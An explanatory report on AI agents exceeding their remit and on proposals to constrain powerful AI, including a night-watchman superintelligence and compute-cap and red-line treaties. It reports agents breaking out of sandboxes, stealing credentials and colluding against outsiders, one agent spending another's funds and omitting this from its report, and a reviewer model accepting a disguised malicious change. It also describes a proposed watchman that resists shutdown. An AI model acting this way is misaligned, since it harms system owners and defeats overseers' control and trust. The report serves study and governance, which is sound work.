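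The agents' behaviour supports some parts of the argument for unlimited expansion and counts against others. They collected passwords, computing resources and internet access because these might be useful, much as the instrumental convergence thesis predicts. Of the 100 agents sampled, 66 showed a general interest in obtaining shared infrastructure or credentials. But many did not protect themselves. Some ran experiments that were likely to crash their own runs, in order to get results that would help the others. One agent told another to go ahead only if it accepted "permadeath", and the second agent accepted.

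An agent that cared only about its own score would have little reason to do this unless it had already given up on passing. Some had, but METR also found many agents that helped with no clear benefit to themselves, and it noticed none that used the others' work without contributing. The forum post *When Models Identify as a Swarm* suggests that talking to one another may have led the agents to see themselves as parts of a collective. A commenter thinks it more likely that they expected favours in return, though METR found only a few explicit trades. OpenAI's explanation is that it had trained the models to work together through an official tool, and the habit spread to channels it had not approved. Whatever the reason, identical models with separate assignments did cooperate against outsiders, which until then had been mostly a theoretical concern.

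The impossible tasks also show that a stopping point is a weaker safeguard than it seems. "Retrieve this flag" has a definite end, but for a persistent agent that can't reach it, a large budget makes the task practically endless. OpenAI had trained its main model to be persistent, and it found that agents could become more likely to join the message board as their tasks got harder and they did more reasoning.

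### Other tests and a cancelled release

Less than two weeks after the attack, the AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar problem. In a test from 25 to 28 July, agents had to break into a simulated network. OpenAI says the prompt named the systems in scope and several that were not. AISI counted 19 cases of unsanctioned action on the live internet across 122 attempts, according to its technical paper, as quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's weblog. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 contacted the maintainer of a real software project as part of an attempted attack. None of the attempts succeeded, and AISI knew of no real harm. Two of the 19 cases involved GPT-5.6 Sol, and the rest involved another company's models.

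AISI then built a simulation to measure this kind of conduct without endangering anyone. In September, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on the software supply chain more often than earlier OpenAI models did. But OpenAI reports in its safety overview for Astra that, in its own tests, the model generally broke security and safety rules less often than GPT-5.6 Sol did.

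Both findings could be true. A model may break rules less often on average and still be more likely to complete a difficult attack when it has the opportunity, partly because it is better at attacking. The average rate of rule-breaking is less useful than the rate of completed attacks for judging the risk of rare disasters. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that not observing failures does not show that the model is reliable in every setting.

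Days after AISI's report, OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, told Live Science that the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization". This is somewhat reassuring, because the company tested for the problem, found it and held the model back. But it also means a leading developer could not get its newest model to stay within its remit well enough in time for the launch.

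A later disclosure shows how an agent can reason its way around a limit. Tom's Guide's *An OpenAI agent questioned whether stealing crypto was ethical* describes an agent that needed test currency, which has no monetary value, for a training task in June and couldn't get any in the approved way. The agent found someone else's account and asked itself whether using the funds was ethical. It decided that they were effectively abandoned, spent some, and left this out of its final report. OpenAI discovered the incident only in September. The sum was trivial, but the agent had relied on its own guess about whether anyone would mind instead of getting the owner's permission.

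### The case that the tests mislead

Many of these incidents happened in conditions that ordinary customers never face. According to Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue*, Google, Meta and Anthropic traced their cases to misconfigured tests that left the systems connected to the internet. A model told to attack a simulated company may reasonably treat whatever it can reach as part of the simulation. AISI was unsure how far the agents in its test recognized that they were dealing with real people. Such cases show that the testers failed to restrict the models' access, but they are much weaker evidence of whether a model would have circumvented restrictions that were in place.

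This defence does not work for the Hugging Face attack, because the agents there broke through barriers and often knew they were out of bounds. OpenAI instead argues that it had removed its usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. After the attack, it tested how often a model would compromise systems outside its task during ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, the instructions and surrounding software from its products could cut that rate more than a hundredfold. So instructions can make a very large difference, even to a model that has learned bad habits.

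Still, a hundredfold reduction may not be enough when agents are numerous and share what they find. If 5% of 20,000 agents would break out without the safeguards and 0.05% with them, the safeguards would cut the number from 1,000 to about ten. But the number that misbehave on their own matters less if most of the others will follow. In July, one agent's message was enough to start the board, and one agent's discovery set off the main attack.

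Most deployments are far less dangerous than that. In ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI*, the security executive Zack Korman says an agent is unlikely to have committed a crime in the background while someone is chatting with it, but he thinks the risk rises dramatically when people give an agent a long, difficult task and walk away. The railway's assistant is at the safe end of this range because its tasks are short and achievable, and a passenger reads every answer. But nobody knows how many of the more ambitious deployments stay within their remit, because many companies don't monitor their agents closely enough to tell. By late September OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations that its models might have affected their systems, and it was still investigating.

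### Permissions and reviewers

Withholding access is more dependable than giving instructions, because it doesn't rely on the agent's memory or judgement. If Yue's agent had been able to read her mail but not delete it, forgetting the rule would have done no harm. Removing access also helped end the attack on Hugging Face. When the company revoked the stolen credentials on 13 July, the remaining agents' access stopped working, and some waited for it to return.

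But software enforces permissions, and software has flaws. OpenAI's agents were supposed to have no route to the internet, but they found one through previously unknown weaknesses. If an agent is good at finding such weaknesses, a limit on what it can do may be no stronger than an instruction, which works only if the agent obeys it. OpenAI's answer is to use several independent barriers, so that an agent would have to defeat all of them. Developers must then make sure that the barriers are independent, since agents in July repeatedly used one shared service to get past several restrictions.

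Another safeguard is a reviewer that approves or blocks risky actions, as Soto recommends. OpenAI tested its automatic reviewer, which is another AI model, on records from the attack and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. METR's experience suggests some caution about such reviewers. One of its AI analysts failed to make clear that an agent had used a false description to disguise a malicious change to Hugging Face's code. Asked to look again, a second analyst suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because the other agents had approved the change. Research on correlated errors also suggests that a reviewer that judges actions in the same way as the agent may accept the agent's excuses.

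### What a narrow assignment guarantees

A narrow assignment gives people a standard for judging what an agent does. If an agent assigned to research health spending tries to break into a government website, a monitor can flag the attempt as outside the task without understanding the agent's motives. With a vague assignment such as "help the company grow", it would be much harder to tell when the agent had exceeded its assignment.

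Giving a general system one small task does not limit the means it will use, because it can draw on everything it knows. The risk is greatest when the approved methods fail. Developers can reduce it by checking that tasks are possible, limiting how long an agent may work on them, and rewarding it for reporting that it is stuck. These measures would have removed much of the pressure that led to the July attack, but they would not have corrected what the model had learned in training.

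Limiting a general system to one task gives the strongest guarantee of safety when the task needs almost no access. A timetable assistant that can only read the timetable and reply to passengers can do little worse than give a wrong or offensive answer, whatever else its model could do. It is nearly as safe as a narrow system, provided it can't break out of its software. An agent that manages the railway's repairs would have to order parts, change schedules and send instructions to staff, so its operators couldn't restrict it this way without making it useless.

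## A superintelligence whose only duty is to keep the peace

The night watchman is at the opposite extreme from the timetable assistant. It is a superintelligence powerful enough to stop any government from starting a war, and its only job is to keep the peace. *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* sets out the idea (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence). An alignment researcher wrote it after spending a week at Forethought, a group that studies how the world should handle the arrival of advanced AI.

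The name comes from political philosophy, where a night-watchman state protects people from violence and theft, keeps a monopoly on force, and does nothing else. Robert Nozick popularised the concept in the 1970s. In the new proposal, an AI does this job for the whole world, with countries in place of citizens.

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, made a similar suggestion in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011). He wanted a "powerful yet limited" AI to keep the planet under control while people worked out how to handle the Singularity, runaway growth in machine intelligence. His 2012 article, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, describes an AI with mildly superhuman intelligence and surveillance powers that would delay the Singularity or prevent it for good. According to *Nanny AI*, a reference entry, the AI would also block any technology that might hinder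 it and hand over control to another AI at a set time. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon objected that making such a nanny safe would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of building a fully benevolent AI.

The night watchman would itself be a superintelligence, whereas the nanny would hold superintelligence back. Drexler and the researcher David Dalrymple had been considering almost the same idea, under almost the same name, in 2022.

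### What the watchman would do

The proposal is meant for a crisis in which the United States and China are racing to build superintelligence and people expect it to arrive within a year or two. A country that is falling behind might start a nuclear war to avoid being at its rival's mercy. If many people have powerful AI instead, a small group could release an engineered virus. The proposal also assumes that developers have more or less worked out how to train AIs they can trust. A leading power, or a coalition, would then build the watchman.

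The superintelligence's main duty would be to prevent invasions, genocide and large-scale bioterrorism, and it would leave individual murders to the police. If it saw Russia preparing to invade Poland, it would tell Russia that the attack was going to fail. If Russia went ahead anyway, the superintelligence would destroy the weapons without injuring anyone.

The watchman would have several other duties:

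- watch the world closely enough to spot such threats, while intruding as little as possible
- stop anyone from building a rival superintelligence, or inspect the rival to make sure it would not interfere
- resist attempts to shut it down or change its aims, except through procedures agreed in advance
- block premature claims to large parts of space
- prevent other permanent arrangements, such as a dictatorship that uses AI to stay in power
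- stop extortion and other underhanded tactics in negotiations

The researcher explains the duty about space with an imaginary treaty from 1700, in which England gives up its claims in Canada in exchange for the whole Milky Way outside the Earth. Nobody today would consider it binding, because the governments that signed it couldn't speak for later generations and had no idea what they were giving away.

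### Whether rivals could agree to it

The major powers would have to negotiate a specification, a document setting out the watchman's duties. They would also have to inspect the watchman's training closely enough to confirm that the developers had followed the specification and had not built in a backdoor, a hidden way to control the AI. The researcher thinks it is reasonable to hope for about half of this, enough that the powers would mostly trust the process.

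The argument for optimism about reaching an agreement is that every major power has a strong interest in avoiding war. *A night-watchman ASI* compares the negotiations to those over the US Constitution, when the states disagreed about the slave trade and representation but preferred many possible compromises to having no union. Such compromises can also do harm, as the Constitution did by protecting the slave trade for twenty years. The paper acknowledges that getting China to agree might require an exception for an invasion of Taiwan.

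Whether a power signs would depend on how it rates its chances without a deal. Suppose each of two rivals values winning the race at 100, a shared peace at 55, and defeat or catastrophe at 0. Each should sign if it puts its chance of winning below 55%. If both put it at 45%, with a 10% chance of catastrophe, both sign. If both are overconfident and put it at 60%, neither signs, though they can't both be right. An agreement is therefore easiest to reach while nobody knows who is ahead, and it may become impossible once one side thinks it knows.

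The specification could not cover every dispute in advance. A panel of people, perhaps with AI advisers, could interpret it as a court interprets a statute. Alternatively, the superintelligence could predict what such a panel would decide, or work out a fair bargain between the powers.

Changing the watchman's duties, or retiring it, would require a consensus of the major powers. The rules should not name the United States and China, because those countries might not matter much in a hundred years. Requiring consensus protects the watchman from capture by one government, but it also makes mistakes harder to correct. If there were five powers and each had an independent 80% chance of supporting a correction, all five would support it about a third of the time.

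### A watchman on every probe

Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026), published in August, extends the idea to other stars. Its immediate source is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported the scenario's release in July. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. A supplement on governing space briefly suggests that every probe sent to colonise another star system could carry a watchman to stop the colonists from seizing resources that belong to others. Forethought's article credits earlier writers with similar ideas and works out how such a system might operate.

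The main reason to put a watchman on each probe is distance. Forethought cites Kevin Kohler's observation that empires have held together when messages took up to about three months to arrive. A message to the nearest star takes more than four years. If someone conquered a distant galaxy, its neighbours might not find out for millions of years, and they might prefer to strengthen their own defences instead of retaliating. Punishment would come too late to deter anyone, so enforcement would have to be local.

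Forethought worries about three things that a single lawless colony could do to everyone else. It could use up resources in a race to claim more of them. It could create suffering on an enormous scale. It might also trigger vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in empty space that would spread at the speed of light and destroy all matter in its path. Damon Binder, whom Forethought cites, gives about a 25% chance that vacuum decay can be triggered deliberately.

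Under the proposal, each watchman would remain stronger than anyone else in its colony, which might require it to monitor industrial growth and the building of new AIs. It would let another probe leave only if the probe carried a copy of the watchman and obeyed rules against wasteful racing. Very slow probes and those without self-copying machinery could be exempt. The watchmen would have to be in place from the start, because one that set out later might never catch up with a colony that had already gone wrong.

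The watchmen could also enforce agreements between distant people. Without them, someone in the Andromeda galaxy could break a promise to someone on Earth, who wouldn't find out for two million years. Forethought suggests that the watchmen might also collect taxes for shared purposes, such as scientific research or defence against aliens.

The watchmen would have to be extraordinarily reliable. Forethought wants the expected number of failures, across all colonies and the whole future, to be far below one. It describes billions of galaxies with millions of star systems each, or at least 10¹⁵ systems. To keep the expected number of failures to 0.01, each system's watchman could have at most a one in 10¹⁷ chance of ever failing. If only one colony in a thousand would do something terrible when its watchman failed, the limit would be one in 10¹⁴. Forethought hopes that backups, error correction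 and mathematically verified software could achieve this, though it says perfect reliability is impossible today.

### How much the watchman resembles a swarm

The watchmen on the probes would be nearly identical AIs that spread through space at close to the speed of light and tolerate no equals. They would have most of the structure of a homogenising swarm.

| Feature | Homogenising swarm | Watchman on Earth | Watchmen on probes |
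|---|---|---|---|
| Copies itself | As much as it can | Not necessarily, but may build better versions | One copy goes with each new probe |
| Prevents rivals | Usually | Yes | Yes, in every colony |
| Gathers resources | Without limit | Enough to stay strongest, perhaps by trading | Enough to stay strongest in each colony |
| Improves itself | If this helps it spread | Yes, as part of its job | Receives updates to its rules |
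| Resists change | Yes | Yes, except by agreed procedures | Yes, except from a legitimate authority |
| Converts what it reaches | Yes | No | No |
| Has a stopping point | No | Retirement by consensus | Possibly, once galaxies can no longer affect each other |

The most important difference is that a swarm turns a star system into more of itself, whereas a watchman would let the inhabitants run their own affairs as long as they did not break a few rules. A swarm also spreads in order to make more copies, while the number of watchmen would depend on how many probes other people chose to launch.

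A watchman may still need a great deal of power. If it relied on force alone, it would have to be stronger than any alliance that might form against it, which would mean controlling more than half of the colony's military strength if everyone else could unite. It could manage with much less force if it watched people closely enough to stop them while their preparations were still small. Limiting either its force or its surveillance would therefore require more of the other, perhaps an overbearing amount.

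The watchman's job on Earth also includes improving itself, or building better successors, so that it can safely let other people have more capable AIs. The researcher would let it earn money in the world economy to pay for this. Each improvement in the AIs it permits would then give it a reason to expand, even though it doesn't want to expand for its own sake.

If the watchman's goal were to make peace as likely as possible, it could always gain a little more certainty by taking another weapon or watching another home, much as Bostrom's AI keeps recounting its paperclips. That goal could even favor eliminating people, since a world without them would have no wars. To avoid this, the watchman would have to treat its duties as limits on when it may intervene, and accept that some risk of war would remain.

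### Whether keeping the peace is a narrow duty

Taiwan is the obvious difficulty, because China regards the island as part of its territory and could describe an invasion as a domestic matter. A commenter on *A night-watchman ASI* asks what the watchman should do if China sent police officers to Taiwan to arrest people. Stopping them would mean treating Taiwan as a separate country, while letting them through would mean accepting China's claim. The negotiators could settle the matter in advance by writing an exception into the specification, but they would have to choose a side to do so.

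The same commenter imagines a government that commits genocide against a regional minority, which then tries to secede. The watchman must prevent genocide, so it would have to intervene inside the country. But the specification would also need to cover what happens afterwards, since returning the region to its former government could endanger the minority again.

Propaganda is harder still, because it involves no weapons. Another commenter suggests that a superintelligence under American or Chinese control could be told to disrupt the other country's culture, with terrible results. A peacekeeping AI that ignored this might let one country destroy the other without any fighting. To prevent that, it would have to distinguish manipulation from ordinary persuasion, and so decide what people may say to one another. The commenter adds that a small error here could do more lasting damage than errors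 in other duties.

The ban on underhanded negotiation raises a similar problem, because an AI that decided which threats were fair would have a say in almost every treaty. The researcher's example, a government that threatens to publish drawings of Muhammad unless Muslim countries sign an agreement, is clearly extortion. But a critic points out that nearly all negotiation uses some advantage over the other side, and a threat to cut off trade or withdraw an army can be ordinary.

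Banning war would change negotiations even if the watchman never took part in them. Countries now bargain knowing that war is the last resort. A commenter argues that the outcome of negotiations would depend heavily on what replaced war as the fallback when talks fail. On Earth, the fallback could be that everyone keeps the property they have now. Space has no equivalent because nobody owns the stars yet. A power that disliked the proposed fallback might refuse to have a watchman. The proposal tries to leave the division of the universe to wiser people in the future, but the powers might insist on settling part of that division first.

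Enforcing property rights could entrench inequality. *Contra AI 2040 on permanent inequality* objects that, in the AI Futures Project's scenario, people can sell their claims to distant galaxies, so those who were rich before superintelligence could end up owning most of the universe for good. It argues that resources would determine how long people could live, as well as how comfortably. By preventing theft, the watchmen could protect a division that most people thought unjust. One idea in the supplement is to distribute 10% of the resources now, 10% in a century, 10% in a millennium, and so on. A commenter expects people to exploit any such scheme by cloning themselves to collect more shares, and the reply is that the rules could count all the clones as one person. The watchmen would then also need rules about who counts as a separate person.

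One commenter describes a much narrower guardian, inspired by the novels of Charles Stross, that would intervene only to prevent the creation of other powerful self-improving AIs. The commenter thinks it would probably also have to stop self-replicating weapons such as engineered viruses, but considers general peacekeeping far more difficult. This guardian would have fewer political judgements to make, but it would leave countries free to fight one another, so it would be less useful in the crisis that the night watchman is supposed to prevent.

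### An impartial judge

Since the duty requires so much judgement, the proposal depends partly on finding a judge everyone accepts. An AI might have some advantages in this role, because it would be hard to bribe and its makers could train it to use its surveillance only for keeping the peace.

A commenter doubts that these advantages would change much. Powerful countries could already find reasonably neutral people to settle their disputes, but they seldom agree to obey those people's decisions. They could also use existing technology to make stronger promises to one another, but they often don't know what they want to promise. Governments may therefore not want an impartial ruling on what matters most to them. A superintelligent judge would not remove that reluctance, though it could enforce a ruling once they had agreed to accept it.

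In one variant of the proposal, a Chinese watchman would oversee the United States and its allies, and an American watchman would oversee everyone else. Two watchmen might be easier to accept than one because the arrangement would require less trust. But the dispute over Taiwan would return as a dispute between the watchmen, since the American one might try to stop an invasion and the Chinese one might try to stop the American one.

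### Lock-in, shared flaws and surveillance

Forethought concedes that sending out the watchmen would lock in part of the future. Rules that were too broad or too hard to change could prevent moral progress, but if they were too weak or too easy to change, someone would find a way around them. Forethought wants people to take their time deciding the rules before any probe leaves, and to let legitimate authorities update them later.

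Updates would travel slowly over long distances. If a colony 100 light-years away discovered a serious mistake in its watchman's rules, it would take a century to tell Earth and another century to get an answer. As the universe expands, the most distant colonies would eventually stop receiving messages at all. In a reply to the article *A nightwatchman on every probe*, a reader suggests learning from smaller steps first, by giving people ten times more resources, seeing what goes wrong, and then repeating this within the solar system.

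A flaw shared by all the watchmen could be disastrous, because each would be the strongest power in its colony. Forethought suggests giving them different designs that enforce the same rules, but acknowledges that more designs would make it more likely that at least one is flawed. The same trade-off arises for any large population of AIs.

The watchmen would also have to monitor human activity extensively, perhaps including every large industrial site. Even a very accurate watchman would accuse innocent people. Suppose it examines 10,000 suspicious projects a year, of which one is a real weapon, and wrongly flags one harmless project in a thousand. It would then flag about ten harmless projects for each real weapon.

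An AI could at least keep secrets better than a human inspector. A commenter on the original proposal notes that a person who searches a laboratory can't forget what else they saw there, whereas an AI could report only on banned weapons and have the rest of its memory erased. Another replies that people would have little reason to believe the searches were limited to weapons, and that governments would be tempted to use them for other purposes. Forethought would not trust any present government with such powers, because a government could also use technology for finding terrorists to find dissidents.

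Making the watchmen temporary could reduce these drawbacks. They could switch themselves off once people had settled every reachable star and galaxies had drifted too far apart to affect one another. Under some cosmological theories, most lives would come after that point, so only a small fraction of people would ever live under surveillance. But the watchmen could then no longer stop a colony from creating vast suffering.

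### Where the safety would come from

The watchman would be narrow only in its remit. Its abilities would be general, and its work would have no natural end. Because it would be stronger than every government and have a duty to resist being shut down, nobody could enforce the remit from outside, and only its own goals could keep it within those limits.

The proposal therefore depends on developers having already solved the alignment problem, which the researcher openly assumes. Muehlhauser and Salamon's objection to the AI Nanny applies at least as strongly here, since the watchman is meant to be far more intelligent. The watchman would also need a demanding form of corrigibility. It would have to refuse an order to stop from one government but obey one from the right group of governments, even if it could see that one of them had been deceived.

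Training a superintelligence only to keep the peace would not ensure that it cared about nothing else. A commenter points to experiments in which narrow training changed a model's behaviour on unrelated subjects, and argues that the AI would probably end up with many other values too. It might then not be politically neutral, and the governments asked to accept it would know this. The commenter favours a variant of the proposal that divides the job among several AIs. One would decide what to do, another would check that the decision fell within the remit, and a third would act. This would help most if the three did not share flaws.

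If alignment were solved, some people would want a superintelligence to do more than keep the peace. One commenter suggests that it might be better to build one that helps everyone flourish. Another argues that if there is still a risk that the AI will cause extinction, nobody should give it the power to settle international conflicts, and if there isn't, people should give it more ambitious goals.

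A narrow duty can limit the damage from a badly chosen goal, but only if the AI faithfully follows the goal it is given. Developers might know how to make an AI follow a specification faithfully and still not know what to put in it. An AI that faithfully followed a mistaken theory of human flourishing could spoil every part of life, while a mistake in a short list of prohibitions would affect fewer things. Rival governments could also agree that they don't want a nuclear war without agreeing on what makes a good life.

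Forethought supports the watchmen, but says it would probably oppose them if nobody could guarantee that they would enforce only the agreed rules. It expects that people will eventually be able to build provably secure AIs with precisely defined remits. But no such guarantee exists even for today's agents, which are far weaker and which their developers can still switch off.

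## Treaties that would limit which AI systems may be built

If governments built a night watchman, a superintelligence whose only job was to keep the peace, it would enforce their agreement by itself. Most other proposals for an AI treaty rely on human inspectors, and several would forbid any superintelligence, including a night watchman.

The drafts differ in what inspectors would look for. Some cap the computation used to train a system. Others forbid particular abilities or actions, such as self-replication, and a few would forbid AIs that can suffer or have a claim to rights. None permits a system merely because it has a single purpose, though some allow for systems that can do only one kind of task.

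### Caps on training

A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which a rule applies. It serves as a stand-in for ability, because developers can estimate the computation before training a system, but nobody can reliably predict the system's ability that early. Developers measure computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is a single addition or multiplication. By 2025, about 30 models had been trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

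In *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), Andrea Miotti proposed banning all systems above 10²⁴ FLOP. Developers of systems between 10²¹ and 10²⁴ FLOP would have to show that they followed safety rules, such as bringing in outside auditors. Human-level AI and superintelligence would be illegal however little computation they took. The ban would also cover possession and use, so companies would have to switch off many of the models they now sell.

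*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written for MIRI, proposes a much more detailed treaty. It would ban training a new model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP or giving an existing one more than 10²³ FLOP of further training. Below those limits, only runs above 10²² FLOP would need approval, and inspectors would monitor them.

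Countries would have 120 days to move every cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips into declared facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few individuals. Someone could secretly use a cluster just under the limit to do a small training run of 10²² FLOP in about a week, but a banned run of 10²⁴ FLOP would take two years.

| | Miotti | Scher and colleagues |
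|---|---|---|
| Training banned above | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP, or 10²³ for further training |
| Oversight starts at | 10²¹ FLOP | 10²² FLOP |
| Existing models above the cap | Banned, including their use | May keep running |
| Narrow AI above the cap | No exemption in the main ban | Exemptions case by case |
| Limits on research | Only through the ban on human-level AI and beyond | A list of restricted subjects |

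Many existing models already exceed the cap in both drafts. DeepSeek-V3, a freely available Chinese model, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had passed 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues would let people keep using these models because many have public weights that nobody could recall. Their agreement would therefore not rule out a swarm of existing models, some of which can already copy themselves under easy conditions. Tracking chips would limit where large copies could run, but small ones could use hardware below the limit.

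### What a fixed threshold buys after three years

A cap on computation gets weaker as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. After t years, a run at a fixed cap C achieves what would take

C × 3ᵗ

with today's methods. After three years 3ᵗ is 27, so a legal run of 10²⁴ FLOP would match a run of 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP today. The resulting system would not be 27 times as capable, because ability rises much more slowly than computation. But it would be roughly level with models well above the present cap.

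To hold ability constant, the treaty's administrators would have to cut the cap to about 3.7 × 10²² FLOP by the end of the third year. The smallest cluster they had to track would shrink in the same proportion, from 16 H100s to about 0.6 of one. According to MIRI's *Summary*, an H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, so the new threshold would equal about two to six home computers, and inspectors would need to worry about anyone who owned that many. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor people's own computers and think it would be wrong to do so.

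The threefold figure is an average, and progress can come in jumps. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the type of neural network behind modern language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2. That is nearly two years of average progress from one invention, and another such invention could arrive with little warning.

Both drafts allow the thresholds to change. Miotti proposes reviewing them at least once a year. In the MIRI agreement, the head of the technical body could make an emergency change immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the United States and China approved it. Neither arrangement helps much if the safe level of computation falls below what inspectors can detect.

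Scher and colleagues therefore want to slow the research itself. If methods improved by only 30% a year, training runs at a fixed computation cap would achieve about 2.2 times as much after three years, instead of 27 times as much. The agreement would restrict research into training methods that greatly increase general ability or reduce the computation needed to reach it. It would also restrict research into ways to train a model across scattered computers, and the design and manufacture of better AI chips. Some of this work would continue under supervision. The rest would be illegal, and so would funding, teaching or publishing it.

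Researchers are harder to monitor than chips. The drafters estimate that the leading AI companies have only about 5,000 technical staff, so governments could interview many of them and track where they worked. But a few people with ordinary computers could develop a different approach to AI without attracting attention. The drafters acknowledge this and rely partly on whistleblowers, who could claim asylum abroad.

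### Exemptions for narrow systems

The computation used in training is a poor guide to how general a system is. In 2024 EvolutionaryScale, a company that builds AI for biology, announced that it had trained ESM3, a model of proteins, with just over 10²⁴ FLOP. ESM3 can't write software or manage a business, but it would exceed the cap in both drafts. AlphaFold took far less computation, so a cap at this level would not have prevented it, though its successors might take more.

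Under the MIRI agreement, the technical body could let developers exceed the cap for self-driving vehicles, medical technology, safety tests and other work that the body's head considered safe. Either the United States or China could veto an exemption. The agreement also encourages research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, climate modelling and robots for specific tasks, as long as the research doesn't advance general abilities.

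A companion draft, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, appears on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It would require a two-thirds vote of a 15-member council for any exemption, and the council would include the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. Its research limits are broader, covering any improvement in the methods behind leading models and all research into kinds of AI other than machine learning. No clause protects work on narrow applications, so a researcher who developed a more efficient way to train protein models might violate the treaty if the method also worked for language models.

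That overlap would cause problems under either version. Methods often move from one field to another, and AlphaFold uses attention, the central technique in language models. The MIRI agreement would address this by limiting any training run above 10²² FLOP to a list of approved methods, so developers of large narrow systems would have to wait for approval before using new ones.

### Enforcement, from inspections to air strikes

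With 2025 methods, training a model requires much faster connections between chips than running a finished one does. Inspectors could therefore restrict a data center to running models by limiting the speed of its cables. They could also install cameras, measure power use, and rerun declared work to check that the owner had described it honestly. If they still couldn't tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

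A country that suspected cheating could ask for a challenge inspection, and the accused country would have 24 hours to open the site. But the governing council would have to approve each inspection unanimously, and at first its only members would be the United States and China. As drafted, either could block an inspection of its own territory. The companion draft avoids this by requiring only a majority vote of its larger council. Scher and colleagues expect the two powers to rely heavily on their own intelligence services in any case.

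Article XII covers continuing violations. It applies to any state or group, including countries that never joined the treaty, if credible evidence shows it is developing superintelligence. Except in emergencies, members would first try sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council. If these failed, members could sabotage the project with cyberattacks, seize its chips, or destroy its hardware by military force.

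Under the article, any such attack must be necessary and proportionate, and the attacker must publicly explain which activities it is trying to stop and what would end the operation. The attacker may not annex territory or try to change the target country's government. Other members agree not to treat an attack that meets these conditions as aggression. The council would review each attack afterwards, but it has only two members, and either could block the council from condemning that member's own attack.

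The drafters cite the Israeli and American air strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025 as evidence that states already act this way. They spell out the threat because they think a clear threat is more likely to deter violations.

### Red lines for replication and self-improvement

Other proposals set red lines, which are things that an AI must never do or be able to do. These address the fear of a swarm more directly than compute caps do, since many of them mention self-replication.

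ControlAI, a campaign group that Miotti heads, published *A Narrow Path* in 2024. According to starship006 (2024), a blogger who criticised the plan, it sets four conditions: "No AIs improving AIs", no AIs capable of breaking out of their environment, no unbounded AIs, and no AIs that are superhuman at general tasks. The second condition would implicitly rule out self-replication on other people's machines.

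The first condition is extremely broad. Taken literally, it would forbid an AI company from using an AI coding tool to fix a bug in its training software. Scher and colleagues note that some large technology companies claim AI already writes a substantial share of their code. starship006 calls the conditions fairly costly and expects the measures needed to meet them to be unpopular.

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, took a narrower approach in Beijing in March 2024. Its *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* says that no AI should be able to "copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance", as quoted in DailyAI's *Western, Chinese scientists draw AI development ‘red lines’*. This limit covers both exact copies and new systems of similar or greater ability.

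The rule lets companies start a million copies of a model, as long as people approve and help. It is less clear whether the rule forbids the ability to self-replicate or only the act. If it forbids the ability, the developers of several freely available models have already broken it, because those models can install working copies of themselves when told to and anyone can remove their restrictions. If it forbids only the act, inspectors might find nothing wrong until copies were spreading. The World Economic Forum (2025), for example, describes an act when it lists "engaging in unauthorized self-replication" among behaviours to prohibit.

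A later statement from the same group, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, would require developers to show their own governments that a system won't cross lines like these. Countries could then deny market access to developers who failed. Inspectors would not have to prove that a system is dangerous, but someone would still have to decide what evidence is enough, because no test can show that a general model would never copy itself.

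Former heads of state and Nobel laureates supported the most prominent appeal, the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched during the UN General Assembly in September 2025. It asks governments to agree on "clear and verifiable red lines" by the end of 2026, with strong enforcement. Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI* points out that the appeal doesn't specify what the lines should be. The campaign's website includes self-improvement among its examples, but the signatories endorsed only the general appeal.

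Work on the details of these treaties has been slow. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026) reports that experts identified seven areas where lines might be drawn, from the manipulation of children to loss of control, but did not fully agree on the lines themselves. The Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Humanity at the Threshold* (July 2026) opposes fully automated recursive self-improvement, in which each AI builds a better successor, unless people can monitor and halt it. ControlAI would forbid this work even if a person monitored it.

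Some critics ask why campaigners want to ban specific behaviours instead of superintelligence itself, which could probably find a way around any particular prohibition. Supporters reply that the ban on self-improvement is meant to stop development before it reaches superintelligence. In a 2025 statement, the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on superintelligence itself until there is broad scientific consensus that it is safe and strong public support for it. In a comment quoted in The Decoder's *The AI pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence*, Stuart Russell described this as a proposal to require adequate safety measures, not a ban "in the usual sense".

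### Bans on a kind of mind

In *Artificial Suffering* (2021), the philosopher Thomas Metzinger proposed a ban, lasting until 2050, on research that aims to create artificial consciousness or knowingly risks doing so. He worried that a conscious AI might suffer in ways its makers didn't recognise, and that one mistake could multiply the suffering enormously because software is so easy to copy. For Metzinger, the suffering of a swarm of AIs might be a catastrophe even if the swarm never harmed a human being.

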